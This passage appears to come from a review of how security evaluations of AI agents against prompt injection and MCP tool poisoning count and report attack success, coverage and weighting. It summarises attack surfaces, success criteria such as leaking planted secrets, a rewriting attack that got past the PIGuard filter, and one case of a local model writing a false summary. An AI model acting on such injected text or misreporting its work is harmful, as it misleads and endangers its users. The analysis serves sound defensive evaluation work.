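The success column combines different kinds of outcome. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a model compromise, hostile text changes what the model writes. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable change, such as a payment or a deleted file. MCPTox measures agent compromise, since it never runs the proposed call. AgentDojo checks for system impact, though in a simulated bank or inbox. AgentFence mixes levels because it counts both a corrupted memory and a forbidden tool call as breaks. A 40% success rate on MCPTox and a 40%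 success rate on AgentDojo would describe different events, even for the same model.

### A high coverage figure on the wrong list

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 23 of their 25 attack classes (92%), but put the hostile text in a tool's description in 26 of their 45 scenarios (58%). This was sensible because every framework they tested exposes that field and most earlier research concerns it. Those 26 scenarios produced 1,460 of the 2,113 successful attacks (69%). The overall success rate therefore mostly measures attacks through tool descriptions, even though the tests covered most of the attack classes.

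Coverage of surfaces needs a different list, such as one containing tool descriptions, input definitions, outputs, images, stored memory and messages from other agents. A study that examines a few surfaces carefully can have low coverage. Sakib and colleagues tested two of these six surfaces, or 33%, but their experiment compares those two much better than the framework study does.

Neither figure measures coverage of tool combinations. The legitimate server in the framework study always offered the same five tools, so trying more attack classes would provide no information about a session with 50 tools. Testing all 20 ordered pairs of five tools could still leave every surface except tool outputs untested.

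Checkpoint coverage describes the defence, while the other figures describe the test. Shaikh and Montaruli added no mediator to their agents, so the tested system would cover none of Tallam's seven checkpoints, apart from incidental obstacles such as Pydantic AI's name check. The same experiment can therefore cover 92% of attack classes and almost no checkpoints. An owner who reads "92% coverage" in a product description should ask what was on the list.

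### The 22.9% with its conditions

Shaikh and Montaruli disclose more than most researchers, so their overall attack success rate can be restated with its conditions.

Between 22 and 24 July 2026, the researchers tested every available combination of 18 models, 12 configurations and 45 attack scenarios with one harmless request. They assumed the user had installed a hostile MCP server. The attacker controlled that server's tool descriptions, input definitions and responses, but not the user's messages, the system prompt, the framework's code or the model. A second server offered five legitimate tools. Both servers ran on the researchers' machine, the tool list stayed fixed, and no mediator checked the calls.

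The attacks extended published techniques, and their texts were the same for every model. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a call containing the attacker's address or the planted secret, tried to read the planted file, used a prohibited tool, or caused a request to reach the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 counted combinations (22.9%).

The count leaves out 237 errors and 268 skipped combinations. Four frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5, which accounts for 180 of the skips. The other 88 seem to come from one scenario, about attacks between agents, that five configurations couldn't run. The paper is unclear about this scenario. It names only AG2 as supporting the test but counts 120 attempts, and AG2 with 18 models could account for only 18 of them.

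Another scenario puts hostile text in a tool's name. In eight configurations, the model never saw that text because the model provider's interface or the framework rejected the name. Shaikh and Montaruli explain these rejections but not how they scored them. They must have counted AG2's rejections as failed attacks, since AG2 has no errors or skips in the results. Excluding all such rejections would raise the overall rate by less than half a point, so the missing explanation matters little here.

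Other choices matter more:

| Change to the count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As published | 22.9% |
| Errors count as failed attacks | 22.4% |
| Errors count as successful attacks | 24.9% |
| Pydantic AI's 250 blocked attacks left out | 23.6% |
| Reading the planted file doesn't count | 19.8% |
| The 14 groups of attacks in the results weighted equally | 17.8% |
| Only the 26 scenarios in tool descriptions | 27.2% |

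The choice between the published weighting and the equal weighting changes the result by five points, about twice the whole range that the errors allow. The equal weighting is no more correct than the published one, because neither reflects how often real attackers use each method, which the study didn't measure.

The mix of models matters most. Only two of the 18 models, Mistral Large 2 and GLM-5, had a rate between 20% and 25%, so the 22.9% average is accurate for this experiment but would be a poor prediction for most agents that use just one model. It also doesn't cover utility, long conversations or attacks that damage data, because the researchers didn't test these.

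Eight of the model identifiers have no date, so the provider could serve a newer model under the same name. Someone who repeats the experiment next year and gets 15% may be unable to tell whether the old models have become safer or the provider has replaced them.

### Templates for reporting a test

Dehghantanha's survey includes a short reporting template that covers the system's version, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the policies, the tool list and the limits on how fast the agent may act. It also includes random seeds and hashes of prompts and policies. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so two testers who publish the same policy hash almost certainly used the same policy, even if neither has published the policy.

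This would answer many questions about what the testers ran, but fewer about how they counted the results. Dehghantanha recommends treating partial outcomes "conservatively" as failures, which presumably means failures of the agent. A reader who took it to mean failures of the attack could get a completely different result. In Huang and colleagues' test of seven applications, Claude Desktop's attack success rate was either 0% or 25%, depending on how one partial success was counted.

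*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, adds the attacker's capabilities, the agent's level of autonomy and the prompts given to any model used as a judge. It also recommends showing how results change as the agent takes more steps, which an overall average can hide. Baek and colleagues ask for the agent's permissions, the contents of its memory at the start, how any team of agents is arranged and a record of each run. They also want testers to report the attacker's budget and whether the attacks were adapted to the defence.

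A record of each run would help to resolve the contradictions in AgentFence's figures, which no list of versions or seeds can explain.

### Maps of defences and guidance

To describe defences, Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide an MCP system into six layers: the model, the host application, the client, the server, the network connection and the registry from which users get their tools. For each of 49 attacks, they name the earliest layer that could prevent it and a fallback layer that could limit the damage. For example, if a tool becomes malicious after approval, the registry could have examined only the harmless version, so the host has to catch the change while the agent runs.

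The map makes gaps easy to see. Of the 13 defences, 11 are positioned to stop tool poisoning, but none is positioned to stop poisoned messages between agents. The percentages for each layer are less useful. The network layer has only four attacks, so a defence scores 50% by covering two. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that only one defence covers any of the four, but two others score 25% each in their table. They also give the product ToolHive 100% for the registry layer, although their attack-by-attack table seems to credit it with none of that layer's attacks.

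Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security guidance documents on how well they cover 193 threats to teams of agents. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, then organised and reduced the list, with an expert review. The guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%.

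The guidance directly addresses only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%), although its score of 65.3% could be mistaken for coverage of about two thirds. Both figures can be correct if the score is an average divided by the maximum of three points. If the lowest possible score is one, a document that addressed none of the threats would still get 33.3%. The ranking may help someone choose which guidance to read first, but it provides no evidence that agents built with the top-ranked guidance resist more attacks.

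### An Internet-Draft and the US government's work

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more formal proposal. Its four authors work at China Mobile and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is still only version 00 of an Internet-Draft, dated 5 July 2026, with an intended status of "informational". It expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone updates it, and the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

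The draft has 55 measures, each a pass rate. The testers combine them into one score out of 100, with weights they can adjust to the kind of agent and business. A case counts as a failure if the agent doesn't respond in time. If the same rule applied to every error in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, their attack success rate would be 24.9%.

Suppose an agent scores 90 in three of the draft's four areas and 40 in the fourth. With equal weights, its total is 77.5, in the medium-risk range. If the testers give the weak area a weight of 10% and the others 30% each, the total is 85, in the low-risk range. The draft also requires a low-risk agent to have no serious defects, so the agent might not get the better rating. Either way, readers can't interpret the total without the weights.

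Han and colleagues recommend publishing an evaluation's target, environment, boundaries and constraints along with its results, so that readers don't apply the score to other versions or products. Their own test of the agent OpenClaw, which they ran with a commercial Qwen model and a smaller local one, shows why this matters. In one task, the commercial model detected that a paper's link was wrong and stopped, while the local model downloaded the file and wrote a false summary. The draft records both results but gives OpenClaw a single score of 0 for that measure.

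In the United States, NIST (2026) published a request from CAISI in January 2026 for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. Comments closed on 9 March, and NIST plans to use them in voluntary guidelines and in CAISI's own evaluations. The paper by Nguyen and colleagues was one of the responses. In February, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative's priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

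A more recent NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), offers a draft taxonomy of attacks and a glossary, and is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). Shared terms could help testers state which surface they attacked. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents, including keeping evidence. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it doesn't cover prompt injection. None of these documents is yet a standard for what a security evaluation should report.

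### The cost of disclosure

A company has a reasonable case against publishing everything. Keeping a copy of every environment and a record of every run takes storage and staff time, and the records may contain customers' messages, which the company can't simply publish. Baek and colleagues also point out that even a full release may not make a result reproducible, because the test may depend on a commercial model or an outside service that later changes.

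There is much less reason to leave out basic facts about the test. Ravindran and Deochake explain in a few sentences that they used 16 tools and 20 scenarios, all in the style of MCP, and that other kinds of agent might fail differently. A statement of how many attempts the attacker had, or whether errors count, would be just as brief. In the studies compared here, these facts often affect the interpretation of a score more than a random seed would.

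### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Han and colleagues warn that complete evaluation data could reveal an agent's memory capacity, its limit on simultaneous tasks and the thresholds for calling tools. An attacker could use these to overload the system. This warning conflicts directly with Dehghantanha's template, which includes rate limits among the details to report. Their draft also forbids testers to publish newly discovered attack chains directly, though it calls for them to disclose the evaluation's boundaries.

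Testers can avoid part of this conflict by reporting the conditions of a test without its attack texts. For example, they can report that the attacker controlled one of two servers without publishing a working attack. They can also publish hashes of policies, so that readers can check whether two policies are identical without seeing them. But an owner can't learn from a hash what a policy permits, and a rate limit is useful to readers only if the report gives the number. Testers therefore have to choose between publishing the rate limit, which makes the report more complete, and withholding it, which keeps the system slightly safer.

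Keeping a defence secret also gives limited protection. The program that Ma and colleagues used to rewrite attacks got past the filter PIGuard 28.0% of the time without any information about which defence it faced, so leaving the filter's name out of a report would not have stopped those attacks.

Publishing attack texts has another drawback that is harder to avoid. Developers may train their models on the published texts, deliberately or not, which makes later scores less informative about new attacks. Holding back some texts would protect later tests, but outsiders then couldn't check whether those texts were fair.

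### Results that go out of date

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) lists staleness among the main problems with security benchmarks for agents. A detailed description of a system can be obsolete within weeks if the developer replaces the model or a server changes its tools, which is a good reason not to treat a detailed report as a lasting certificate. A shorter report wouldn't solve this, because a score without a date or tool list becomes obsolete just as quickly, and the system's owner has no way to notice.

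Dehghantanha proposes repeating the tests whenever the system changes and blocking a release if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points for any route of attack. This is sensible in principle, but the limit is too tight for small tests. Dehghantanha gives 100 trials per route as an example. If the true rate stays at 20% and the trials are independent, a second run of 100 would still show a rise of more than two points about a third of the time. Reducing these false alarms to about one comparison in twenty would take roughly 2,200 trials per route in each run.
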